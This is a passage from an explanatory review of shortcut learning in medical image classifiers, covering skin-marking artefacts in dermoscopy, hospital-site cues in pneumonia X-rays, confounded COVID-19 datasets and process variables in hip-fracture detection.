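These experiments show that adding a mark can change the output of one marketed product, sometimes drastically. The usual explanation is that the network learned to associate marks with melanoma because dermatologists had marked the lesions they found suspicious. This is plausible, but adding marks to test images cannot confirm it. Confirming it would require knowing how often ink and scale bars accompanied melanoma in the more than 150,000 images used to train the product.

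If the network had learned that measured lesions are suspicious, all six scale bars should have raised its scores, but two had no significant effect on specificity. It may instead have been responding to the appearance of particular bars, or to makes of instrument that were common among its training melanomas.

The same classifier also reacted to dark corners, which no one adds on purpose. They appear in dermoscopic images because the instrument's lens is round and the picture is rectangular. Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021), in *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, added small, medium and large dark corners to images of 233 lesions. The small and medium ones made little difference. The large ones lowered specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%, or 15 more false alarms among 173 benign lesions, but left the AUC unchanged. The effect is far smaller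 than that of ink, but it means that a higher score after something is added to an image isn't by itself evidence that the classifier has learned to associate the addition with clinical suspicion.

A third possibility is that ink looks like disease. Violet-blue ink on skin resembles dark pigment, and a network may confuse the two even if ink and melanoma were unrelated in its training data. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, offer some evidence for this from 12,563 ordinary clinical photographs. They trained a second network to find ink in each picture and reported how often it occurred with each diagnosis:

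| Diagnosis | Share of images with ink |
|---|---|
| Actinic keratosis (a precancerous rough patch) | 76% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 74% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 68% |
| Other | 66% |
| Melanoma | 58% |
| Seborrheic keratosis (a harmless warty growth) | 58% |
| Nevus | 48% |

Ink was present in 66% of the collection as a whole, but in a smaller share of the melanomas. If a network relied on these rates alone, ink should make it favour basal cell carcinoma over melanoma. Instead, the more the network's predictions relied on ink, the more accurate they were for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis and the less accurate for everything else. This would be expected if ink pushed the network towards those two diagnoses. Both can be darkly pigmented, so Pfau and colleagues suggest that their visual similarity to ink is responsible, though they say this needs confirmation.

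They also trained a network on the ink alone, with the rest of each picture blanked out. Its accuracy was 28%, no better than always naming the most common diagnosis, so the shape and amount of ink did not help it predict the diagnosis. However, every picture had ink, so the experiment could not test whether the presence of ink matters.

The researchers also resampled the training images so that ink was equally common in every diagnosis, which lowered the average AUC only from 0.757 to 0.746. They then blanked out the lesions in the test images and left the ink. The original network gave the same diagnosis as before for 52% of the images, while the balanced one switched to "Other" for 79%. Some of the original network's matches could be coincidence, because a network that falls back on a common diagnosis will often repeat its earlier answer. Still, the contrast suggests that how often ink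 appeared with each diagnosis in the training data had some influence on how the network used ink.

### Ink follows the biopsy

In that collection, ink marked the planned biopsy site, and a laboratory had confirmed every diagnosis from tissue. Someone had therefore been worried enough to cut into every lesion, including the harmless ones, and about half of the ordinary moles had ink. In *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021) similarly count a harmless mole as "suspicious" if a clinician had doubted it enough to order a biopsy.

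Because ink tracks the decision to biopsy, its value as a clue to melanoma depends on which other lesions are in the collection. Suppose clinicians ink 60% of the lesions they biopsy and never ink the others. In a collection of biopsied lesions only, ink is equally common in melanomas and moles, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A second collection has 1,000 biopsied melanomas and 9,000 moles, of which only 1,000 were biopsied. Ink appears in 600 melanomas (60%) and 600 moles (6.7%), so its likelihood ratio is 9. Clinicians use ink the same way in both collections, but learning to detect it would help a network tell melanomas from moles only in the second.

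In the photographs that Pfau and colleagues used, the ratio between melanoma and ordinary moles was 58/48, or about 1.2. Every lesion in the collection had been biopsied, so it cannot be used to estimate the ratio in a collection that also includes lesions without a biopsy. The pictures also came from several sources, and some of the differences in the table may reflect the habits of particular clinics.

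Petrie and colleagues trained two networks on two tasks using the ISIC Archive, a mixed public collection of more than 23,000 dermoscopic images from clinics in several countries. One task was to separate melanoma from everything else, and the networks' AUCs were 0.92 and 0.91. The other was to separate lesions that called for a biopsy from lesions to follow over time, and both networks had an AUC of 0.99. The researchers assigned the labels for this second task by rule, counting a lesion as "biopsy" if its diagnosis was cancer or one of two other worrying conditions, or if a laboratory had examined tissue from it.

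So the networks were better at predicting something close to the clinician's decision than at predicting melanoma, even though the researchers had cropped out rulers, ink and other objects where they could. Part of the reason must be that clinicians decide by looking at the mole, which is also in the image. Another part may be that images of biopsied and non-biopsied moles came from different clinics with different cameras. The study was about blur and colour shifts and did not try to separate these causes.

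### Hiding the lesion

A different kind of experiment measures how much an image reveals about the diagnosis once the lesion is removed. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) removed information in steps from 2,594 ISIC Archive images. They first blacked out the lesion but kept its outline. Then they covered the outline with a black rectangle, and finally they enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the 299-by-299 image. It covered somewhat less when the lesion was off centre and part of the rectangle fell outside the image. At each step they trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on others altered in the same way.

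With the large rectangle in place, the AUC was still 0.711, compared with 0.863 on full images. As a check, the team also trained a network on completely black images, and its AUC was 0.50, the level expected from chance. They point out that 0.711 is higher than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had achieved on 100 images from the same archive. The comparison is loose because the dermatologists saw different pictures, but a network should not come close to their score with the lesion hidden.

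Visible marks were the most obvious possible confounders. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) checked the same 2,594 images by hand, along with 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They recorded seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, the edge of the contact gel, gel bubbles, rulers, ink, and coloured patches stuck to the skin. None had more than a modest correlation with malignancy. Networks could detect the marks easily, however. Classifiers trained to detect rulers and ink had AUCs of 0.98 on full ISIC images, and with 90% of the picture covered they still had AUCs of 0.88 for rulers and 0.81 for ink.

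Together, the two results mean that the surroundings of a lesion hold information about the diagnosis, but that no single visible mark accounts for most of it. Bissoto and colleagues give two explanations, which could both be true. One is that networks combine many weak cues. For example, a cue present in 30% of melanomas and 20% of moles would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and an AUC of only 0.55 if used alone. Five such cues in one picture, if independent, would have a combined ratio of 1.5⁵, or 7.6, enough to raise a probability of 3% to 19%. Few pictures would have all five, and real artefacts are not independent, since gel edges and gel bubbles come from the same gel. The other explanation, which the researchers think more likely, is that differences in equipment or procedure leave traces too subtle for people to see. That would also fit their limited success in making networks unlearn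 the seven artefacts.

Another result in the 2020 paper suggests a third, more mundane explanation for part of the effect. The team repeated the experiment after replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of all the training images, so that every lesion had the same surroundings.

| Images used for training and testing | AUC with real surroundings | AUC with averaged surroundings |
|---|---|---|
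| Full image | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Lesion blacked out, outline kept | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Rectangle over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Large rectangle | 0.711 | 0.598 |

In the bottom right cell, the pictures should differ in almost nothing except the rectangle, yet the AUC is 0.598 rather than 0.50, so the rectangle itself must be informative. The researchers centred it on the lesion, which shows where the lesion is, and made it bigger than 250 pixels for lesions that needed it, which shows that those lesions are large. Melanomas tend to be larger than harmless moles, though size in these pictures also depends on how closely the photographer framed the lesion. Very roughly, the rectangle could account for almost half of the difference between 0.50 and 0.711. Some of the rest may also be legitimate, because the skin around a lesion can give real context for a diagnosis.

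These networks had no lesion to learn from, so they show what a network can extract from the surroundings when it has nothing else. A network trained on full images may use the surroundings much less. The top row of the table is a better guide to that case. Removing the real surroundings from full images lowered AUC by 0.048, a noticeable loss, but most of the performance remained.

The effect also held across archives. Networks trained on ISIC images and tested on the Atlas had an AUC of 0.835 with full images and 0.715 with the large rectangle. Bissoto and colleagues took this as a sign that the two collections share some of the same bias, although if the rectangle reveals a lesion's size, it would do that in both collections.

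### Counting the marks

Until recently, estimates of how common these marks are relied on small hand-labelled samples. *DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, October 2026) provides labels for the same seven artefacts in 20,211 images from three public collections. Two automatic systems labelled every image. Where they disagreed, a dermatologist and a computer vision researcher decided independently and then settled their differences. The two people agreed almost perfectly on rulers (a kappa of 0.98, where 1 is complete agreement) and least well on gel edges (0.69). In a spot check of labels on which the automatic systems had agreed, 2.8% of those for the largest collection were wrong.

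That collection is ISIC-2019, which has 19,000 of the images, and 20.3% of them show a ruler. A single tick mark at the edge of the picture counts as a ruler. PH2, a set of 200 images from one Portuguese hospital, has no rulers, so a network trained on it could not have learned to use them. The published figures are broken down by collection, not by diagnosis. But the labels include each image's identifier, and ISIC-2019 has a diagnosis for every image, so a researcher can now match the two and count how often a ruler appears with melanoma. Narla and colleagues did not report this count for their own data in 2018.

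Coloured patches should be counted in the same way, because they may cause missed cancers, whereas ink and scale bars mostly caused false alarms in the Heidelberg experiments. Petrie and colleagues found large coloured disks beside the lesion in several thousand ISIC images of ordinary moles, and in early experiments their networks used the disks as cues. A network that has learned to associate a disk with a harmless mole could give a falsely low score to a melanoma photographed next to one. Petrie and colleagues cropped out the disks and did not report how much the disks had affected the results.

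The largest differences in the new labels have little to do with whether anyone found a lesion suspicious. Dark corners appear in 92.0% of the PH2 images and in 1.7% of those in Derm7pt, a set of 1,011 images drawn from the Atlas. A network trained on both could identify the source of most images from the corners alone, which makes them the same kind of cue as hospital site.

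## Hospital site and portable scanners, from pneumonia in 2018 to COVID-19

A chest X-ray contains traces of the hospital that took it, and hospitals differ widely in what share of their patients have pneumonia. In 2018 Zech and colleagues measured how much a network could use those traces to predict pneumonia. They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems, trained networks on images from one or both of the two larger systems, and kept the third for external tests. To their knowledge, nobody had yet checked whether networks trained to detect pneumonia worked on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data.

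### Three hospital systems

| Hospital system | X-rays | Patients | Mean age | Pneumonia labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH), Maryland | 112,120 | 30,805 | 46.9 | 1,353 (1.2%) |
| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63.2 | 14,515 (34.2%) |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 49.6 | 39 (1.0%) |

The researchers think two things could explain Mount Sinai's very high pneumonia rate. First, most of its X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The NIH archive doesn't include this information, but its low pneumonia rate suggests many outpatients. Second, the team had applied a looser labelling rule to Mount Sinai's reports.

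The looser rule probably doesn't fully explain the gap in pneumonia rates. It should have raised the rate of every finding, but lung nodules were rarer at Mount Sinai (1.3%) than at NIH (5.6%), so the patients must have differed too. These data don't show how much of the pneumonia gap comes from sicker patients and how much from the labels. Either way, a network can predict the label better if it can identify the hospital.

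The table below gives the AUC of each network on each set of test images.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images, but only when the test set mixed the two hospitals. On images from either hospital alone, it did about as well as the network trained only there. In Indiana, its AUC was 0.815.

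That was still the best result of the three networks in Indiana, so pooling the data did not obviously harm the network, but it did make the internal test misleading. At a threshold that caught 95% of pneumonia cases, the network correctly cleared 70.6% of patients without pneumonia in the mixed test set. In Indiana, with the threshold reset to catch at least that share of cases, it cleared only 23.0%, and almost 99% of the patients it flagged did not have pneumonia.

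External performance was significantly worse in three of the five comparisons. The two exceptions were the single-hospital networks tested in Indiana, where 39 pneumonia cases were too few to reveal a modest drop in performance.

### What the hospital alone is worth

After outside reviewers read the analysis, the team added a deliberately simple model that does not use the image and assigns every patient their hospital's average pneumonia rate. Its AUC on the mixed test set was 0.861.

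This follows from the sizes of the two hospitals' test sets and their pneumonia rates. The mixed set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At 34.2% and 1.2%, they would include about 2,869 and 265 pneumonia cases, so 92% of the cases came from Mount Sinai. Of the roughly 27,300 images without pneumonia, 80% came from NIH. To get the AUC, one matches every case with every non-case and counts a tie as half. There are three kinds of pair:

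| Pair | Share of all pairs | Trivial model's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Case from Mount Sinai, non-case from NIH | 73.1% | Right |
| Both from the same hospital | 25.2% | Tie |
| Case from NIH, non-case from Mount Sinai | 1.7% | Wrong |

AUC = 0.731 + 0.252/2 = 0.857

The remaining difference from 0.861 is mostly due to the pneumonia rate in the test images. The paper's accuracy figures imply a rate of about 35.7% at Mount Sinai, which gives an AUC of 0.860. On this test set, a model that uses no information from the lungs did better than the network trained at NIH and about as well as the one trained at Mount Sinai.

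The same method explains the overall AUC of 0.931. Knowing the site doesn't help to rank pairs from the same hospital, and the network's AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 within the hospitals mean that it ranked about 79% of those pairs correctly. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have ranked about 98% of the pairs from different hospitals correctly.

Recognising the hospital may not account for all of that 98%, because inpatients with pneumonia at Mount Sinai may also have had more obvious disease. The network trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned that the two hospitals have different pneumonia rates, yet its AUC also rose when the team mixed the test sets, from 0.802 and 0.717 on the separate sets to 0.862 on the combined one. It apparently already gave higher scores to the kind of image that Mount Sinai produces.

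### Pulling the disease rates apart

To isolate the effect of the disease rates, the team built five sets of patients, each with 10,000 from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the rate was the same for men and women. Only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. The third column below, calculated as above, gives the AUC that a model would get by using only the patient's hospital to predict pneumonia.

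| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network's internal AUC | Network's AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test data. As the rates moved apart in either direction, its internal AUC rose and its AUC in Indiana fell. A developer who looked only at the internal column would choose the network in the top row, which did worst in Indiana.

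The internal gains are well established, but the losses in Indiana are less certain because they are based on only 39 cases. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.55 to 0.73 for the top row and 0.65 to 0.82 for the balanced set, so the consistent trend is stronger evidence than any single figure. The lopsided sets also took nearly all their pneumonia cases from one hospital, which might by itself have made the networks less adaptable. That seems unlikely to explain the whole loss, since the earlier network trained only on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.756 in Indiana, though it had more training images.

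Other networks have performed better at a new hospital. *CheXternal* (2021) took eight networks trained on Stanford's chest X-rays and tested them on 420 images from NIH, where they did about as well as radiologists or better. The paper contrasts this result with the earlier failures and suggests that larger and better datasets may explain the difference. Training on images from a single hospital system may also have helped, because it left the networks no differences between systems to exploit.

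*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports much less encouraging results. Several kinds of network trained on one public collection did consistently poorly on images from another. The drop in performance depended more on the pair of collections than on the type of network. AUC fell much less than F1, a score that depends on the threshold for flagging a patient. In one extreme case, a network trained on NIH images flagged almost nobody in MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, with a sensitivity of 0.1% and a specificity of 99.9%.

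AUC can hide this kind of failure because a network can rank patients reasonably well while giving all of them a risk that is far too low. Zech and colleagues had found a similar problem when they compared predicted risks with actual rates. Ideally, the actual rate rises by one percentage point for each point of predicted risk. It rose by about ten points for the network trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai, and by about a twentieth of a point for the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH.

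### How a network recognises a hospital

In a separate experiment, the 2018 team trained a network to identify the hospital system from the image alone. It correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 images from NIH (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%). It was right on 737 of 771 images (95.6%) from Indiana, which had supplied far fewer training images.

The easiest clue to an image's hospital was the metal token marking left or right, because its appearance and position often differ between hospitals. Heatmaps showed that the network had learned to detect these tokens, but it could also identify the hospital without them. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 squares and calculated a separate prediction for each square. On average, about 36 of the 49 squares were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such squares.

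The network's filters also draw on pixels around each square, so a square near a token may pick up some of the token's signal. Even so, covering the tokens would probably not hide which hospital an image came from. The researchers suggest that the other clues could include exposure settings, image processing and file compression. Similar traces of scanner and hospital appear in hip X-rays and in microscope slides of tumours.

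Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem, because images also differ between departments. Of the 39,574 Mount Sinai images with a recorded scanner type, 31,838 were portable scans. A network distinguished portable scans made on the wards from those made in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The emergency department used a different make of machine, and its archived images had distinctive text and inverted colours, so that air appeared white. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

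A model that used only the department to predict pneumonia would have an AUC of 0.51 on these portable scans, barely better than guessing, because the two departments' pneumonia rates are fairly close and 93% of the scans came from the wards. Even with equal numbers from each department, the AUC would be only 0.54. A network can therefore detect a cue perfectly and gain almost nothing from it. The department would be a more useful cue if the patients differed more, and the researchers give intensive care and outpatient clinics as an example.

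### The word PORTABLE

Some portable X-rays have the word PORTABLE printed on them. In a 2018 essay, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech published heatmaps from a network trained on the NIH images. The heatmaps show how the disease risk suggested by each square of the image compares with the dataset average.

For a patient with an enlarged heart, the heatmap correctly highlighted the heart. It also highlighted the PORTABLE label and the side marker, which probably belonged to that portable machine. In a second patient with an enlarged heart, the area around the side marker of an ordinary scanner lowered the predicted risk. The network seemed to base its estimate on the heart, then adjust it according to the machine.

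The pneumonia examples are worse. The network gave one patient a risk of 5%, higher than for 97.5% of the images in the dataset. Most of that risk came from the lower edges of the image, while two of the most suspicious parts of the right lung lowered it. Another patient had a predicted risk of 2.4%. The suspicious area in the upper right lung lowered it considerably, while the image edges, the side marker and the word PORTABLE raised it. Zech had the impression that the network relied on such features more for pneumonia than for enlarged hearts, probably because the signs of pneumonia are harder to detect.

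These few chosen images don't show how often the network behaved this way. A heatmap also shows where a prediction came from, but not why. The bottom edge of an image might reveal a portable scanner, a particular room or a radiologist who tends to suspect pneumonia. The NIH data did not record which scans were portable, so Zech could not measure how much more common pneumonia was among them or test the network on them alone. The essay also doesn't report erasing the word PORTABLE to see whether the score changed.

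Zech's more lasting argument in the essay is that a model can do well on external tests by using a cue that isn't worth learning. Hospitals everywhere use portable scanners for their sickest patients, so a network that has learned to rate portable scans as higher risk will probably work at other hospitals too. But the doctor already knew that the patient was too ill to get up, and ordered the X-ray to look for signs of pneumonia in the lungs.

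Suppose (the figures are invented) that 60% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of other patients have portable scans. A model that detects only the scanner type will have an AUC of 0.70 at every hospital where this holds, so it will seem to work in an external test. But if a doctor uses it on a ward where all the patients are too ill to leave their beds, every scan will be portable. The model will then give every patient the same raised risk, and its AUC on the ward will be 0.50. A test would expose the problem only if it compared patients with and without pneumonia who had the same type of scan.

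Such a model could still help sort a queue of unread X-rays so that radiologists see the sickest patients' images first. But a hospital that records the type of scanner used for each X-ray could sort the queue by that record, without a neural network.

### COVID-19 images from separate sources

In early 2020 researchers began training networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Few COVID-19 images were available, so most teams took their positive cases from one small public collection and their negative cases from older archives. As a result, the hospital an image came from often predicted its label perfectly, whereas at Mount Sinai and NIH it had been a strong but imperfect clue.

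As early as April 2020, Maguolo and Nanni showed in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* that the lungs mattered little in such a test. They used the public COVID-19 collection, which then had 144 frontal X-rays, and three older archives. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, then covered the middle with a black square 300 pixels wide, which hid most of the lungs. A network trained on the masked images could still tell the COVID-19 collection from each archive, with an AUC of 0.928 for NIH, 0.987 for Stanford and 0.993 for a set of children's X-rays.

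The network recognised the COVID-19 collection less well than these figures suggest, assigning only 88 of the 144 images to the right source. The collection had no single style because doctors around the world had contributed to it. The AUCs were high largely because the network rarely assigned images from the other archives to this collection. That is still enough to invalidate a test in which every image from the other archives is negative.

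The two researchers then tried a fairer test, again with the lungs covered. They trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 images from the images in two of the archives, and took the negative test images from the third. The AUC was 0.68 when the third archive was NIH, 0.62 when it was Stanford and about 0.4 when it was the children's X-rays. They suggest that the network had learned what the two training archives looked like and classified anything unfamiliar, such as a child's chest, as COVID-19.

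To reduce this confounding, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, used better images and cropped them to the lungs, which removed most of the letters and arrows. They collected 655 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and 1,069 of patients who had had other kinds of pneumonia before the pandemic. With all the sources mixed in both training and test sets, their best network had an AUC of 0.997. They were suspicious because expert radiologists find COVID-19 difficult to diagnose from an X-ray alone. They therefore trained new networks with one source for each disease and tested them on images from those sources and new ones.

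| Source of COVID-19 images | Source of other pneumonia images | AUC, same sources | AUC, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover, Germany | NIH, United States | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia, Spain | Valencia, Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

An AUC of 0.38 is worse than guessing, so the first network tended to score COVID-19 images from the new hospitals lower than the pneumonia images they were tested against. This could happen if, for example, the network had learned to associate brightness with COVID-19 because the German images were brighter than the NIH ones, but the new COVID-19 images were darker than the pneumonia images.

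The Valencia images came from one regional health system, and the same team had prepared both sets in the same way. That helped, but the network still lost most of its apparent skill on images from elsewhere. The pneumonia images were older than the COVID-19 ones, so scanners or working habits may have changed in between. Ben Ahmed and colleagues take the 0.63 as a sign that the second network may have learned something about the disease. They also retrained a network with 80 images of each disease from new sources. Its accuracy on those sources improved, but heatmaps could not show whether it was now using signs of disease.

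### Finding the cues

Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington tried to identify the cues in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). A 2021 account by the university's computer science school, the Allen School, uses their term "worst-case confounding" for datasets in which all positive cases come from one source and all negative cases from another. In it, Janizek explains that existing techniques for weakening a shortcut do not work when the association is perfect. The training data include no COVID-19 patients from the negative source, so nothing in the data distinguishes signs of the disease from signs of the source.

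Most published papers described how to build a model but did not supply the trained one. Because training involves chance, the same instructions can produce different networks. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers therefore built a network representative of dozens of studies, varied it slightly and audited hundreds of versions. The networks did well on test images from the same sources as their training data, but the Allen School reports that their accuracy was "reduced by half" on images from elsewhere. Networks trained on a second dataset, whose images came from a single region, also did worse on outside images. Changing the network's design made little difference.

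The researchers used three methods to find the cues. Saliency maps often highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, image corners and the diaphragm. Next, the researchers trained generative networks to alter negative X-rays until they looked positive, and vice versa. When they gave the altered images to the original networks, the predictions usually flipped, which confirmed that the alterations included features those networks used. Finally, they swapped the written text between a positive and a negative X-ray and found that the predictions depended on the text.

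Swapping the text gives the clearest evidence because it changes one known thing and leaves the lungs unchanged. A saliency map shows only where to look, and a generative network may change several features at once, including real signs of disease. But a swap can test only a cue somebody has already thought of, so the other two methods are useful for suggesting candidates. Janizek also warns that a system may seem to work well on a few X-rays, with its problems becoming clear only over many.

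DeGrave thought doctors probably had not used these models much, since hospitals usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether the hospitals used it for patient care or only for research.

### How many models were fit for use

Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed papers published between January 1 and October 3, 2020, on diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. The University of Cambridge's *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2* reports that their search found 2,212 studies, of which 415 passed an initial screening and 62 passed a further quality check. None of the 62 described a model of potential clinical use.

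The university's announcement applies this verdict to "more than 300" models, but the detailed assessment covered only the 62. Most of the others were excluded earlier because their papers did not describe the methods well enough to be reproduced. That makes them unfit for use as published, but does not show that each had learned a shortcut.

The 62 papers had many faults besides shortcuts, including small samples and missing details. Several of the faults would have encouraged shortcuts or hidden them. Forty-eight papers reported only an internal test. Some teams had used "Frankenstein datasets", made by merging public collections and releasing the result under a new name, so the same image could appear in both the training and the test data. Others had used children's X-rays as their negative cases, so a network could do well by judging the size of the ribcage. Ben Ahmed and colleagues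 point out that the children in one widely used set were between one and five years old, while the average COVID-19 patient was over 40.

The review also warned that a network may associate the front-to-back view, typical of patients who cannot stand, with severe COVID-19. Zech had described a similar cue. DeGrave and Janizek recommend collecting positive and negative cases at the same hospitals, which would stop a network from using the hospital as a perfect clue. The view would still be linked to how ill the patient is.

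Later work supports the emphasis on how people assemble the data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable COVID-19 models, and adds that more data does not necessarily help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative cases, a model could use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both usable shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection put together by computer scientists, but neither was in three collections curated by medical professionals.

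One of those three was the Valencia COVID-19 collection, which also supplied the positive cases for the network whose AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.63. The two results are compatible because the later study compared positive and negative cases within the collection, whereas Ben Ahmed and colleagues had paired its positive cases with pneumonia images from an older archive. Combining a collection that has no detectable shortcut with another collection can introduce one.

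## Hip fracture, 2019: accuracy that vanished when cases were matched

The COVID-19 networks could exploit differences between archives. Badgeley and colleagues collected hip X-rays from a single health system, Mount Sinai, but the patients and the way staff had handled them still varied. The team wanted to know how much of a network's accuracy at detecting fractures came from those differences rather than from the fractures themselves.

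The dataset had 23,602 X-rays from 2008 to 2016, 3% of them with a fracture. The training set had 17,587 images, including 572 with a fracture, and the test set had 5,970, including 207 with a fracture. No patient appeared in both sets.

### Twenty predictions from one image

For each X-ray, the team gathered five facts about the patient: age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall. They also gathered 14 facts about the care process, including the department, scanner, technician, day of the week, radiation dose and time between the order and the image.

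The team used Inception-v3, a network already trained on everyday photographs, and did not retrain it. The network converted each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, which the team reduced to ten principal components, the combinations of those numbers that capture the most variation between images. They then fitted a simple statistical model to these components for each thing they wanted to predict.

The network predicted fracture and all 19 patient and process variables from the image better than chance, including the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and the priority flag (0.79). Its AUC for fracture was 0.78, so it recognised an urgent order about as well as a broken hip. Fifteen of the 19 variables were associated with fracture, and the other four were associated with it on at least one scanner.

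These results show that the image contains traces of the care process, but not that the fracture predictions depend on them. To begin testing whether they do, the team predicted fracture from different sets of information, using only facts known when the image was taken.

| Information used to predict fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.78 |
| Patient | 0.79 |
| Process | 0.89 |
| Patient and process | 0.87 |
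| Image and patient | 0.86 |
| Image, patient and process | 0.91 |

A model given only process variables, which describe how staff had handled the patient, performed much better than the image model. Adding the image to the process variables did not improve performance (p = 0.97).

The image did help when the model also had the patient variables, raising the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91. Some of that gain could come from real signs of fracture, and some from the image supplying information missing from the records. Small differences in this table warrant caution, because the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.87 when patient variables were added to process variables. Adding information should not make a good model worse, so the fitting method or the team's estimates for missing values must have affected the results.

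### Healthy hips that resemble the broken ones

Badgeley and colleagues changed which patients were in the test set so that the patient and process variables no longer predicted fracture. They did this because they could not separate process from disease within the pixels, whereas Agniel's team had separated the two in laboratory records.

In the invented example of the priority flag, staff flagged 18 of the 30 patients with fractures and 97 of the 970 without. To build a matched test set, a researcher keeps all 30 patients with fractures and picks 30 without, 18 flagged and 12 unflagged. The flag now appears in 60% of each group, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A network that detects only the flag has an AUC of 0.75 on the original 1,000 patients and 0.50 on the matched set. A network that detects cracks in the bone keeps its AUC if cracks are equally easy to see in flagged and unflagged patients.

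Few images match exactly on all 19 variables, so the team used Gower's method, which scores the difference between two patients on each variable from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. For each fracture image, they chose the closest remaining image without a fracture and removed it from the pool. They did not retrain the network, so its score for each image stayed the same.

Badgeley and colleagues built one test set with randomly chosen healthy hips and three with increasingly thorough matching. The counts below come from the 2018 preprint, which is more detailed than the journal article.

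| Images without a fracture | AUC | Fractures flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 0.78 | 153 of 207 | 1,480 of 5,763 (26%) |
| Random sample | 0.77 | 155 of 207 | 49 of 209 (23%) |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 161 of 207 | 68 of 198 (34%) |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 | 155 of 207 | 95 of 209 (45%) |
| Matched on patient and process variables | 0.52 | 153 of 207 | 128 of 204 (63%) |

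The same 207 fractures appear in every row, and the network flags about three quarters of them each time, but its false alarm rate on healthy hips changes. In the whole test set, it wrongly flagged 26% of healthy hips. At essentially the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 63% of healthy hips when the patients resembled those with fractures and had received similar care.

The final AUC of 0.52 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the network may have been slightly better than chance, but the test was too small to show it. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 411 images in that set came from only 186 patients, and images of the same person are not independent.

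Matching on age and sex alone barely changed the AUC. Developers who balance their test sets usually do so at random, and a few match on demographics, but neither method would have revealed the problem here. The AUC fell much more when cases were matched on symptoms and process variables. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because matching on symptoms also equalised the odds of fracture on the two most-used scanners. Staff had apparently sent patients with different symptoms to different machines.

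### The detector that passed

The same paper includes a network that kept its accuracy after matching. Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks*, had reported an AUC of 0.994 on emergency patients at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. Two members of that team, William Gale and Luke Oakden-Rayner, also worked on the Mount Sinai study. It repeated the matching experiment on the Adelaide test results and found an AUC of 0.99 with both randomly chosen and matched healthy hips.

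The Adelaide test was easier to pass in one respect, because the researchers had fewer variables to match on. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022), a later study of the same archive, notes that the exact scanner models were not available. The scanner was the variable the Mount Sinai network recognised perfectly, and at Adelaide the matched groups could have differed in scanner without anyone knowing.

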